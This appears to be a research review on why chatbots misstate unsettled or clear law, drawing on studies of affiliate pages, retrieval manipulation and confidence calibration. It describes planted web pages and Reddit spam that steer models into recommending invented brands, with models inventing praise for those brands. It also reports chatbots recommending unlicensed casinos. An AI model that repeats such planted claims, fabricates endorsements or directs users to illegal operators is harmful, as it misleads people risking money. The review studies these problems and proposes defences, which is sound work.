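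A single altered page had little effect unless it came first. When it did, the two most susceptible models included the invented brand in 27 per cent of their answers. When it came second to tenth, the average across six open models was only 1 to 4 per cent.

Models also invented support for the brand. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both recommended a non-existent screen protector and described praise from online communities, but the altered pages contained no such praise. A user reading this would think several independent sources had endorsed the product.

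Luo and Chen found that reasoning made models do worse, and that turning it off lowered the rate by 18 points in one small model and 9 in another. This seems to contradict Ahdritz and Kleiman, whose reasoning models did better than the others. The results may differ because the SMeL Test gave the models a visible clue, such as a fan fiction address, while the altered product pages kept their normal addresses and style, leaving no such clue to reason about. Luo and Chen's comparison is also stronger, because they switched reasoning on and off within the same model, whereas Ahdritz and Kleiman compared different models.

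### Sellers on Reddit

Some of the clearest reports from outside the laboratory concern Reddit. In *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, Koebler (2026) reported for 404 Media that companies selling peptides and hormone replacement therapy had covertly spammed a biohacking forum. The forum's moderators, who said the companies wanted chatbots to pick up the posts, banned new posts on both subjects. This is the moderators' account of the companies' motives, and it doesn't show how often the posts changed a chatbot's answer.

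Zhang and colleagues estimated how large such an effect could be. In a simulation, they took 460 supplement questions from similar forums and added a recommendation for a non-existent compound to the search results. The compound appeared in 46 of the 460 reports (10 per cent). The main obstacle was that the recommendation reached the system for only 99 questions, and nearly half of those reports mentioned the compound. The simulation used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so the rate for current products could be quite different.

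Exposure to this kind of content also varies between companies. Pages that the public can write or edit made up 12.1 per cent of Gemini Deep Research's citations on the 176 general questions, but 0.4 per cent of OpenAI Deep Research's. The researchers couldn't see which pages the two systems had read but not cited.

### From invented brands to legal claims

Luo and Chen studied only recommendations of products and services, and the peptide reports also concern sales. None of these tests planted a false statement about the law. Zhang and colleagues have the nearest result on finance, since their 11 topics included cryptocurrency investment. The three systems they tested mentioned an invented investment in 0 to 30 per cent of reports after receiving text that promoted it, compared with 45 to 100 per cent for an invented roadside assistance service. The researchers suspect that models are more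 sceptical of unknown cryptocurrencies. But each topic had only about 16 questions, and recommending a coin is different from stating how the tax authorities treat it.

Kalshi's legal status should, in one respect, be harder to misrepresent than a restaurant's quality. News organisations have covered the court cases widely, so a search may well return a reliable page that contradicts the affiliates. A promo-code page ranked sixth, below a Reuters report, might have almost no effect.

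In other respects, a model is more likely to accept the legal claim than an invented brand, because "Kalshi is legal in Maryland" is a plausible statement about a real company and appears on many real pages. Luo and Chen tested a defence that keeps a brand only if at least four of the ten retrieved pages mention it, and this removed the invented brand 90 per cent of the time. Applied to claims, the same rule would keep "legal in all 50 states" whenever four of the retrieved pages came from affiliates that had copied it from each other. Court rulings also change quickly, so the model may have no firm knowledge from training to check the pages against.

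### Google's spam policy

Search companies can try to keep manipulative pages out of their results. On 15 May 2026, Google changed its spam policy to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) notes that the change only applied existing rules. Google may act against sites that use spam tactics to appear in AI answers, according to Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) links the change to a BBC investigation that found misleading pages influencing Google's AI Overviews and other major chatbots.

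Google's policy could apply to the hypothetical affiliate with fifty state pages. Google prohibits making pages for specific regions that funnel users to one page, and generating many pages that add little value. But the policy allows affiliate links, and Google says it is unlikely to act against a coupon section that a publisher has properly integrated into its site and labelled as commercial. A well-run promo-code section on a sports broadcaster's site would probably comply. In the European Economic Area, Google doesn't penalise pages for exploiting a host site's reputation, but it may rank them separately from the rest of the site.

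The larger limit is that the policy targets ways of gaming the rankings, so it doesn't cover a page that makes a wrong legal claim without doing so. On 1 October, Google told publishers that it was "critical" to check AI-generated text by hand before publishing it, but this guidance doesn't commit Google to checking their legal claims. Later that month, Google extended its advice on user-generated spam to tools for publishing shared pages and generated content, as Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More*. None of these rules applies to a chatbot that uses another search engine.

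Some evidence suggests that Google's AI answers already discount self-promotion. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) describes consultant Lily Ray's test of 100 queries about business software. When an AI answer cited a "best of" list whose publisher had ranked itself first, it left that brand out of its recommendation 83 per cent of the time. So a citation doesn't prove that the answer adopted the page's claim. The test doesn't establish that Google's policy caused these omissions, and Ray's firm works in a field that sells advice to penalised websites.

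### Source weighting and visible disagreement

Developers can also change how the assistant treats what it finds. Luo and Chen reordered the ten pages so that editorial sites came first, commercial sites next and user-written pages last. In six open models, this reduced the rate of fake recommendations from 50.4 to 42.1 per cent without losing any legitimate ones. Prompting the models to be wary of unfamiliar brands backfired, raising the rate by an average of 10.5 points across all 12 models and by 44 points in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

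The reordering would work poorly for legal questions because "editorial" included licensed media and brands' own websites. On the Maryland question, it would put a sports broadcaster's promo-code page and Kalshi's site in the top group. A legal version would need to rank courts and regulators first and judge news and marketing separately, even when they share a domain.

Removing a whole class of sources is simpler. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight user-generated sites, such as Reddit and Wikipedia, in one system, an automated quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They warn that the score may not reflect the loss of first-hand experience. That loss would matter less for a question about federal derivatives law than for one about restaurants.

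An assistant could instead show the user that its sources disagree. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, developed a way to measure whether it does. A language model splits an answer into separate claims and checks each claim against every retrieved page. The score for a claim is

contradicting pages / (supporting pages + contradicting pages)

Suppose five retrieved pages say that Kalshi is legal everywhere and three report that Maryland disputes this. The claim "Kalshi is legal in Maryland" then scores 3/8. A sentence that describes both positions can score zero, because the method counts a page as supporting a claim even if the page supports only part of the claim.

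The detection step was right on 93 per cent of 2,293 test examples, 1,280 of which contained a real conflict. The researchers then asked three models to write reports from conflicting pages on 100 contested subjects, drawn from the questions Wan and colleagues had collected. About half the claims in the reports were supported by some pages and contradicted by others. Asking the models for caution barely helped. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the share of such claims fell from 51.3 to 50.4 per cent with a brief request to hedge, and to 50.2 per cent with detailed rules. For Qwen3-32B, the detailed rules raised it from 53.9 to 55.8 per cent.

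These figures may make the models look worse than they are. If a report contains "Kalshi claims that its contracts are legal" and then "Maryland claims that they are not", the method can count two conflicted claims, even though the report as a whole is balanced. The method also gives every page equal weight, so a page from a promo-code site counts as much as one from a court.

Telling a model about the conflicts after its first attempt worked better. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 89.0 per cent when it could revise its answers this way. With a general instruction to weigh the evidence, its accuracy was 86.8 per cent. The other three models improved less.

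In one of the revisions that went wrong, a model had correctly answered that Singapore law bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. After the feedback, it changed its answer because four of the retrieved pages said that the act of chewing gum was illegal. Those pages applied the rule for sellers to customers. The person in Baltimore also needs to distinguish between the two.

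## What tests of legal and financial answers show

Journalists, consumer groups and researchers have asked commercial chatbots about gambling, money and law and checked the answers. Their tests show how often chatbots answer incorrectly. None of the tests compared models trained with and without commercial web pages, so they can't show how much of the error comes from those pages.

### Chatbots that recommend unlicensed casinos

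Investigate Europe, a cross-border team of journalists, spent two weeks testing seven chatbots in ten European countries. Some prompts asked for the casinos with the biggest bonuses, others for sites that don't check a player's age. Peigné and Portocarrero (2026) report in *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* that in three quarters of the replies, the chatbots recommended gambling sites with no licence in Europe. Regulators had already blacklisted or fined dozens of these sites.

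Grok, Meta AI and Gemini named unlicensed operators in every country tested when reporters asked for sites without identity checks or outside self-exclusion schemes, which let people block themselves from all licensed gambling sites in a country. Mistral's Le Chat also routinely promoted illicit sites, even in its home country, France. In France, Copilot listed ten casinos without identity checks but warned of fraud and said it did not encourage their use. Claude was the least likely to name unlicensed operators.

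Many of the prompts invited harmful answers. All seven chatbots answered a request for the "top 10 online casinos not on Gamstop in the UK". Gamstop is the British self-exclusion scheme, and licensed sites have to join it, so any accurate list of casinos outside it consists of unlicensed ones. Answering this prompt shows that a chatbot has weak safeguards, but not that it mistakes unlicensed casinos for licensed ones.

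The plainer prompts are more revealing. When reporters in Greece asked ChatGPT for casinos with the best bonuses and fast payouts, it praised ten that were all on the Greek regulator's blacklist. In Austria, Copilot recommended unlicensed casinos in response to the same kind of request. But Investigate Europe published only a combined rate for all prompts, so it is unclear how much lower the three-quarters figure would be for ordinary questions.

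OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is trained to refuse requests that facilitate illicit behaviour and had refused in this case, which seems to conflict with the Greek list. Microsoft said that Copilot draws on various websites and has several layers of protection. Meta, X, Mistral, Anthropic and Google did not reply to Investigate Europe.

The *Guardian*, a partner in the investigation, published the British results. According to eWEEK's *AI Chatbots Point Users to Illegal Gambling Sites, Investigation Finds* (2026), reporters gave five chatbots six prompts about unlicensed casinos, and all five could be pushed into recommending illegal operators. Meta AI called checks on the source of a player's money "a bit of a buzzkill". Only Copilot and ChatGPT opened any answers with a health warning. Google told the *Guardian* that Gemini is designed to be helpful while highlighting risks where appropriate.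 Because the two organisations worked together, their results don't independently confirm each other.

A more independent Dutch study from later in 2026 separated results by type of question. The law consultancy XY Legal Solutions tested ten chat and search tools in August and September, according to *New study finds AI assistants wrongly label unlicensed casinos as KSA-approved* (Evans, 2026). The researchers checked every casino that a tool named against the public register of the KSA, the Dutch gambling regulator. *Dutch Study Finds AI Chatbots Present Unlicensed Casinos As KSA-Approved* (Walsh, 2026) reports that all ten tools named at least one unlicensed operator, and that eight did so after a neutral or leading consumer question, without the user claiming to be researching illegal gambling. Five tools refused the first two questions in a series presented as research, then gave names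 on the third.

Three of the tools (Copilot, Le Chat and Gemini) also gave answers that wrongly implied unlicensed brands were legal or approved. Copilot produced a list of "Top 50 legal casinos" that included unlicensed ones, along with a claim that every casino on the list was connected to the Dutch self-exclusion register.

The study's publisher, the KVA, certifies gambling affiliates as responsible, so it has an interest in showing that other routes to casinos are unsafe. Walsh's article appeared on Gambling.com, which also recommends casinos. However, anyone can check the licences in the register. The KVA described its sample as indicative and warned that answers change with model updates and with when a query is made.

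The law was mostly settled in all these tests. For example, a casino without a Dutch licence may not offer online games in the Netherlands, and appeals courts do not disagree about this. The results therefore show chatbots ignoring or misreporting clear rules, which is a different failure from presenting a contested question as settled.

### Gambling marketing as a "primary dialect"

Paulo Dimas, who heads the Center for Responsible AI in Portugal, blamed training data for the results. Dimas told Investigate Europe that illegal gambling operators flood the web with billions of promotional pages to capture search results, and that models trained on these pages "learn the marketing language of illegal gambling as a primary dialect."

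This is an expert's explanation, and the reporters did not test it. The incentive exists, since the market intelligence firm Yield Sec, which Peigné and Portocarrero cite, estimates that illegal online gambling took in more than €80 billion in 2024, or 71 per cent of the EU market. Some answers also read like advertising, such as Meta AI's description of casinos without identity checks as the "Holy Grail!".

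But "primary" is probably too strong. Common Crawl's July 2026 crawl contained 2.14 billion pages on all subjects, so most of those billions of gambling pages, if they exist, can't have been in it. Filters then remove more pages, and some, such as CuraWeb's, penalise gambling pages. Dimas's explanation is more plausible for a narrow subject, where promotional pages could be most of a model's training data on it.

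The advertising language could also have come from live search. In Poland, Gemini described casinos without verification as "a popular trend in 2026" only weeks into the year. A model trained earlier is unlikely to have learned that from its training data. Gemini may have taken the phrase from a page it had just fetched, or added the current year to an older advertising phrase.

### Savings, tax and consumer rights

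The consumer organisation Which? ran a broader test in the UK in September 2025, which Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?*. It put 40 common questions on money, law, health and consumer rights to six AI tools, and its experts marked the 228 answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. One question contained a deliberate error, asking how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA (a tax-free savings account) when the limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the tax rules, while Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it.

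Answers to another question showed a clear sign of commercial influence. When asked how to claim a tax refund, ChatGPT and Perplexity described the tax authority's free tool but also linked to companies that charge for the same service, some with a reputation for high fees. The links suggest that both found these companies through live search. On flight delays, by contrast, every AI tool understated passengers' rights. Which? called these answers overly friendly to airlines, but summarizing a complicated rule can produce the same error without any influence from marketing.

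Many answers also gave one rule for the whole UK when the rules differ between its parts. The fact-checking charity Full Fact later found the same problem when it asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* also describes chatbots presenting outdated figures and policies as current. Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central false claims on the more sensitive topics. The questions included civic subjects such as voter ID, so the results are weak evidence about areas where affiliates are active.

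Saturn, a UK financial technology company, tested 18 models on 121 questions. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that the models failed to answer correctly in 57 per cent of cases. *Your AI Advisor Is Wrong 57% of the Time* (Chen, 2026) describes the same answers as incorrect or incomplete, and puts the rate at 88 per cent for complex questions. These figures may therefore include answers that left out an exception but said nothing false. Some of the errors were serious. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave pension advice that could have left the customer with a £17,500 tax charge.

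### Confident verdicts on Indian contract law

In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) examined chatbots' legal errors and confidence together. They wrote 60 anonymised scenarios about Indian contract law and gave them to ChatGPT, Perplexity and Meta AI through their consumer interfaces. The prompt told each system to act as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict, a statute and a confidence score from 1 to 10. Fifty scenarios covered established principles. The other ten concerned specific performance, in which a court orders someone to carry out a contract instead of paying damages. Indian judges had discretion over this remedy until a 2018 amendment made it the default, with exceptions.

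The researchers' high-confidence error rate is the share of all answers that were wrong and came with a score of at least 9:

HCER = wrong answers with confidence ≥ 9 / all answers

| | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Perplexity | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on 50 established principles | 46 | 40 | 36 |
| Correct on 10 specific-performance cases | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Wrong answers in total | 7 | 14 | 19 |
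| Wrong answers with confidence of at least 9 | 4 | 9 | 19 |
| High-confidence error rate | 6.7% | 15.0% | 31.7% |

Meta AI gave all its wrong answers a confidence score of 9 or 10, so its scores gave users no warning of errors. ChatGPT had a lower rate of highly confident errors mostly because it made fewer mistakes; more than half of its errors were also highly confident. Average scores ranged from 8.8 to 9.4, and when a system gives 9s this often, many of its errors will meet a threshold of 9. The researchers acknowledge that the role of supreme court judge may also have raised the scores.

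One scenario concerned an open legal question. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the amendment doesn't apply to earlier contracts, then recalled that judgment in late 2024. Meta AI treated the question as settled and rated its answer 10 out of 10. The resemblance to a promo-code page's treatment of Maryland law is striking, but this is a single answer to a prompt that required a definitive one.

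John and colleagues suspect "precedent overfitting", meaning that the many judgments from before 2018 outweigh the newer statute in the models' answers. This would work like the imaginary corpus of 1,000 Kalshi pages, except that most of the documents would be court judgments, which aren't written to sell anything. The evidence for this explanation is thin. Each system got only one fewer case right on specific performance than on the preceding ten cases, which covered damages and contract terms, and the researchers couldn't inspect the models' training data.

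### Close cases and changed wording

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) points out that almost all legal datasets with checkable answers include the correct answer among the options. To find harder questions, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, used 500 US appeals cases in which one judge dissented. They summarised the facts and the best arguments on each side, changed the names, and set the models to be as predictable as possible. They then asked each model 20 times, in identical words, which party should win.

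Claude 3.5 changed sides at least once on 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 per cent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 per cent. A legal expert compared some of the contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in them. They differed only in how much weight they gave each argument. These are 2024 models, so the rates are out of date, but the problem remains. A user who asks once sees one well-argued verdict and can't tell from it that asking again might produce a verdict for the other party.

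Stable answers aren't necessarily accurate. Claude 3.5 gave the most stable answers of the three models but agreed with the court only 53 per cent of the time. Each pair of models agreed at least 70 per cent of the time, possibly because the summaries favoured one side or because the models had been trained on similar text. A chatbot that always gives the same answer about Maryland could likewise be repeating text that every model was trained on.

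*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that wording made even more difference. It tested 15 models on 138 disputes over insurance cover, such as whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Each model was asked about each dispute in nine ways, some of which reversed "yes or no" or asked whether the person was *not* covered. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, the model gave both answers across the different wordings. The models therefore had almost no consistent beliefs about these disputes.

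That result somewhat understates the models' consistency, because a few versions of the question were confusing even for people, such as one that asked whether the model disagreed that someone was not covered. Without the four most disruptive versions, the answers were unanimous in a third of cases. GPT-4 gave the same answer to at least eight of the nine versions in about half the disputes. Most of the other models had little or no post-training, so current chatbots should answer more consistently.

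The trampoline dispute came from a real case in which a US judge asked ChatGPT what "landscaping" means. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues that a single answer sidelines the competing interpretations at issue in such a case.

### Election bets in Texas

Prem and Kshirsagar (2026), in *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?*, tested current chatbots on a variant of the Maryland dispute. Betting on an election is a misdemeanour in Texas, but Kalshi and its competitor Polymarket offer contracts on elections, and whether federal law protects those contracts from the Texas ban is still unsettled. Prem and Kshirsagar argue that the ban should be treated as in force until a court rules otherwise.

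Testers ran five free chatbots ten times each. In one conversation, they asked, "Is betting on elections legal in Texas?" In a new one, they said they lived in Austin and wanted to bet $100 on the state's Senate race, then asked what the odds were and where to place the bet.

All 50 answers to the legal question mentioned the Texas ban, and most added that federal law might override it. But when the user wanted to bet, 48 of 50 answers suggested a prediction market, and 37 presented it as a lawful way to bet. Fewer than half mentioned the ban. When the user then asked about restrictions, the chatbots mentioned the legal dispute but generally still endorsed the markets they had suggested.

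Some of the 37 answers described the law as unsettled. Even so, the difference between the two conversations is the most useful result in any of these tests, because it shows that the chatbots could describe the dispute accurately and then leave it out when it mattered to the user. Removing promotional pages from the training data might not fix this, because the correct information was already available to the model from either training or search.

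Commercial partnerships are another possible explanation. Kalshi and Polymarket have announced deals to put their data into results from Google, Perplexity and Grok. But these deals can't explain all the answers that suggested a market. Only two of the 50 answers didn't suggest one, so at least 18 of the 20 from OpenAI's and Anthropic's chatbots did.

Prem and Kshirsagar used one wording for each question. No one appears to have published a test of how current chatbots answer many different wordings of an open legal question that affiliates write about.

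### Five possible causes

An answer about Kalshi that states no uncertainty could come from promotional text in the pretraining data, but it could also have at least four other causes, and each possible cause needs a different test.

| Possible cause | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Retrain the model without the commercial pages |
| Live search | Ask the same question with search switched off |
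| A leading prompt | Compare a neutral question with one that assumes the answer |
| Outdated knowledge | Compare rules that changed recently with rules that didn't |
| Confused jurisdictions | Ask with and without naming the state or country |

The effect of leading prompts has the most evidence. The user in the Texas test assumed that there was somewhere to place the bet, and the chatbots accepted this. *FramingQA* (2026), a test of nine open models on law, medicine, finance and simulated robotics, also found that models with good accuracy could still change their answers when the question implied a view. *DLawBench* (2026) describes a subtler version in simulated legal consultations, where the model accepts the client's account of the dispute and then uses real legal knowledge to support it. A model could respond the same way to someone who asks, "Kalshi is federally regulated, so I'm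 fine in Maryland, right?"

Confusing one jurisdiction with another may be a particular problem outside the United States. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which examines split appeals from the US, Ireland, and England and Wales, notes that models seem to know US law better than the law of other English-language legal systems, presumably because they were trained on more of it. A web page may truthfully call an online casino "licensed" when its licence is from Curaçao. A chatbot that repeats the word to a Dutch user misleads them, even if its corpus contains no false text.

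Pretraining text and search results can also combine to produce an unqualified answer. A promotional page in the pretraining data might lead a model to search for "Kalshi promo code" rather than "Kalshi court ruling", and the results would then supply the answer. Switching search off would make the answer disappear, even though the pretraining text had shaped the query.

### Tracing an answer to its training data

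When a model's training data is public, researchers can search it for the source of an answer. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the training data of the institute's OLMo models for passages that match an answer word for word. If one of these models wrote "Kalshi is legal in all 50 states", the tool could show whether that phrase was in the training data and on which pages.

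A match shows only that the model could have learned the sentence from that page. A common phrase may appear on thousands of other pages, and a news article that quotes the claim to correct it would match just as well. Finding no match also proves little, because a model can learn a claim from pages that word it differently.

Influence functions try to measure cause. They estimate how much more or less likely an answer would become if a given document had slightly more weight in training:

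influence(d) ≈ g_answer · H⁻¹ g_d

Here g_d is the change to the model's weights that would make document d more likely, and g_answer is the change that would make the answer more likely. H describes how sharply the training penalty rises when the weights change, so H⁻¹ adjusts for directions in which the weights change easily. If the two changes point the same way after this adjustment, the influence is positive and the document supports the answer.

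Estimating the effect of single documents works badly for claims that appear on many pages, because it can badly understate the combined effect of copied pages. In the imaginary corpus, 950 of 1,000 pages end with "legal everywhere", so the model gives that ending a probability of 95 per cent. Removing one of these pages would lower the probability to 949/999, a drop of 0.005 percentage points. Adding up 950 such drops gives less than 5 points, but removing all 950 pages would lower the probability from 95 per cent to zero.

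The method also relies on heavy approximation in large models. Both methods need the training data, and influence functions also need the model's weights, so outsiders can't use either to explain an answer from ChatGPT or Gemini. To find out whether commercial pages as a group change a model's answers, somebody has to train a model without them.

### The missing experiment

The basic design is to train matched models on an open corpus, with and without the commercial pages, and compare their answers. Researchers would first look for affiliate links and disclosures in the original page code, before text extraction removes them, to find pages that earn commissions. They would then prepare three versions of the corpus.

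The full version keeps the commercial pages, and the reduced version replaces them with the same amount of unrelated web text. A model trained on the reduced version might answer differently just because it was trained on fewer pages about Kalshi. A corrected version therefore keeps the commercial pages but rewrites their legal claims to match what courts and regulators had said as of each page's date. The full and corrected models are trained on text that mentions Kalshi equally often, so any difference between their answers is due to the claims.

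The researchers would give all the models the same post-training and test them before and after it. In the brand experiment, instruction tuning removed most of the effect of planted text, so testing at only one stage could be misleading. The researchers would also train each version several times with different random starting points, because even two models trained on the same data can differ by chance.

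Training a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 40 tokens per parameter requires 52 billion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that takes about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, or roughly 280 hours on a processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Five runs of each version would take about 4,200 processor-hours, which is a modest amount of compute.

The researchers would ask the questions with search switched off. Open questions would include whether Kalshi may offer football contracts in Maryland. Settled questions would cover points on which sellers have a reason to mislead, such as whether a casino needs a Dutch licence to serve Dutch customers. Control questions would cover law that affiliate marketers don't write about, such as how many judges normally hear a federal appeal. The researchers would ask each question in several neutral wordings and score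 leading versions separately.

For the open questions, raters who didn't know which model wrote an answer would mark whether it presented the law as settled. They would judge this by the law as it stood on the corpus's last date, not by who eventually won. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) supports this approach by pointing out that the outcome of a legal dispute depends partly on procedure and context, and that a later decision can reverse it.

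If F is the share of flat answers, the effect of the commercial pages' claims is

effect = (F_full − F_corrected)open − (F_full − F_corrected)control

Suppose the full model gives flat answers to 70 per cent of the open questions and 92 per cent of the controls, and the corrected model to 52 and 90 per cent. The rate falls by 18 percentage points on the open questions and 2 on the controls, so the effect is 16 points. The control difference is subtracted because the rewriting might have made the model more hesitant about everything, including questions that deserve a firm answer.

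Precision depends more on the number of separate disputes than on the number of prompts, and questions about Kalshi in fifty states count as roughly one dispute. If the effect varied between disputes with a standard deviation of 20 points, 20 disputes would give the average effect to within about 9 points, and 60 would give it to within about 5. Finding 60 open disputes that affiliates write about may be the hardest part of the project.

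| Result without search | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Full model is flatter on open questions only | Commercial claims make open law look settled |
| Full model also makes more errors on settled law | Commercial claims distort clear rules too |
| Full and corrected models agree, but the reduced model differs | Exposure to the subject matters more than the claims |
| The models differ only before post-training | Post-training hides or removes the effect |
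| No difference at either stage | Search, prompts or post-training are likelier causes |

A second round of tests could give every model the same saved sets of search results, some with a promo-code page and others with a news report. If the full model followed the promo-code page more often than the corrected model did, this would show that pretraining affects which pages a model relies on. A null result would be harder to interpret, because a 1.3-billion-parameter model may be too small to connect what it learned about Kalshi in pretraining with the search results. The researchers would need to repeat the test on a larger model before ruling out the effect.

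## How a model should answer when the law is unsettled

Lawyers regularly advise clients on questions that no court has decided. US tax lawyers have an unusually explicit system for stating how confident they are, with standard phrases for different levels.

### The levels of a tax opinion

If a client asks a lawyer whether a tax position would survive an IRS challenge, the lawyer can reply with a written opinion that uses one of five common phrases.

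| Phrase | Chance of winning that practitioners commonly attach to it |
|---|---|
| "Will" | 90 to 95 per cent or more |
| "Should" | 70 to 75 per cent or more |
| "More likely than not" | Over 50 per cent |
| "Substantial authority" | About 40 per cent |
| "Reasonable basis" | About 20 per cent |

Treasury regulations define "more likely than not" as a likelihood greater than 50 per cent. The other figures are unofficial conventions, and practitioners differ over them by several percentage points.

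The lower levels matter because they help determine whether a taxpayer who loses a dispute owes a penalty. Suppose the taxpayer underpaid by $10,000, enough to count as substantial under the law. They owe the $10,000 with interest, and section 6662 of the tax code normally adds a 20 per cent penalty, or $2,000. They avoid the penalty if they had substantial authority for their position, or if they had a reasonable basis for it and disclosed it on the return. (Stricter rules apply to tax shelters.) A taxpayer can therefore take a position that will probably lose without owing the penalty, if it has a reasonable basis and they disclose it.

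Under the regulation on substantial authority, a position meets the standard if the authorities for it have substantial weight compared with those against it, so two opposing positions can both qualify. Statutes, regulations, court decisions and IRS rulings count as authorities, but articles and lawyers' opinions do not, and a promo-code page would not either. A controlling precedent from the appeals court that would hear the taxpayer's case is enough by itself. The chance that the IRS will never examine the return is irrelevant.

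A chatbot could use these rules to weigh sources, but it shouldn't repeat their terminology. "Substantial authority" probably sounds stronger to most people than "more likely than not", yet it describes a position that is more likely to lose than to win.

### Reasoned opinions and missing facts

When the law is unsettled, a lawyer's opinion letter usually can't just state the conclusion, as it can when the law is clear. The lawyer instead writes a reasoned opinion, which sets out the assumed facts, the authorities on both sides and the steps that lead to the conclusion. The conclusion is often a prediction, such as "a court should hold that the sale is valid". The letter is dated, and the lawyer usually disclaims any duty to update it.

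Law firms can be similarly careful in their public alerts. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Casts Uncertainty Over Prediction Markets for Sports Event Contracts*, a client alert from the US law firm Manatt, explains that the court did not definitively classify Kalshi's contracts as state-regulated betting. The court held only that Kalshi had failed to show it was likely to win, and that the contracts were "likely not swaps". The alert then lists five open legal questions. A chatbot that told users "the Ninth Circuit ruled that Kalshi is illegal" would be presenting a preliminary finding as final.

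The main thing a chatbot lacks is the client's facts. Circular 230, the Treasury's rulebook for tax practitioners, requires advisers to make reasonable efforts to find out the relevant facts when they give written advice. The person in Baltimore has typed one sentence, so the chatbot has to ask for the missing facts or state its assumptions.

A model should ask only for facts that would change the answer, because a conversation with a chatbot is not protected the way a conversation with a lawyer is. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York held in *United States v. Heppner* that a defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged.

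A chatbot also can't offer the assurance that comes with a lawyer's opinion, even when it says a position "should" succeed. A client who relied in good faith on a competent adviser may have a defence against a tax penalty, and a careless firm risks a malpractice claim.

### How readers interpret hedges

A hedge is useful only if it changes what readers do. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested this in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* with people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, 45 for each language pair. Participants saw hard geography questions, each with the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves.

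In English, participants relied on 66 per cent of the replies that opened with strong certainty, and even more often on plain replies that expressed neither certainty nor doubt. If this holds for legal questions, people would rely more on "Kalshi is legal in Maryland" than on "Kalshi is definitely legal in Maryland". Hedges reduced reliance, but less when the same people received replies in Japanese, whose speakers hedge more often in ordinary conversation.

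Rathi and colleagues combined these figures with the error rates of real models:

overreliance risk = share of confident answers that are wrong × share of confident answers that people rely on

For GPT-4o, this gives about 7.5 per cent in English (0.113 × 0.663) and about 11.7 per cent in Japanese (0.149 × 0.789). The calculation assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones, and its two factors come from different sets of questions. GPT-4o is also an old model, and someone about to risk money may read more carefully than someone answering trivia.

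The phrasing of a hedge also seems to matter. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers. Impersonal doubt, as in "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

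A chatbot can mislead people about unsettled law by expressing doubt in the first person. "I'm not sure whether Kalshi is legal in Maryland" suggests that somebody else knows. The chatbot needs to say that the courts disagree, and use "I think" only when predicting who will win.

People also disagree about how much doubt a hedge conveys. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) paid crowdworkers to rate 10,000 AI-written expressions of uncertainty from 0 to 100, with five ratings for each. They identified the workers who had followed the instructions most reliably, then discarded every rating more than one standard deviation from those workers' average for that level of confidence. They kept 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings, about a quarter. If everyone's ratings had followed the same bell curve, they would have kept about two thirds. Careless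 work probably explains part of the difference, but some of it is likely real disagreement about what the words mean.

### Words, numbers and reasons

A percentage is less ambiguous than a word, but the model still has to choose the right percentage. Tao and colleagues compared percentages with words on three sets of factual questions. The table shows GPT-5-mini's expected calibration error, where lower is better.

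| How the model expressed confidence | SimpleQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| In words, with no instruction to hedge | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| In words, after an instruction to hedge when unsure | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| As a percentage | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

The instruction to hedge helped on all three sets. Percentages were better calibrated than words on the hardest set and worse on the other two, but they separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well. The model could rank its answers fairly well with percentages even when the percentages were inaccurate. On PopQA, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one 79 per cent of the time with percentages and 67 per cent of the time with prompted hedges.

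A chatbot can also put a numerical range beside a probability word such as "likely". Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, asked people in 24 countries what probabilities they thought sentences from climate reports conveyed. Their estimates were closer to the intended probabilities when a numerical range appeared beside the word.

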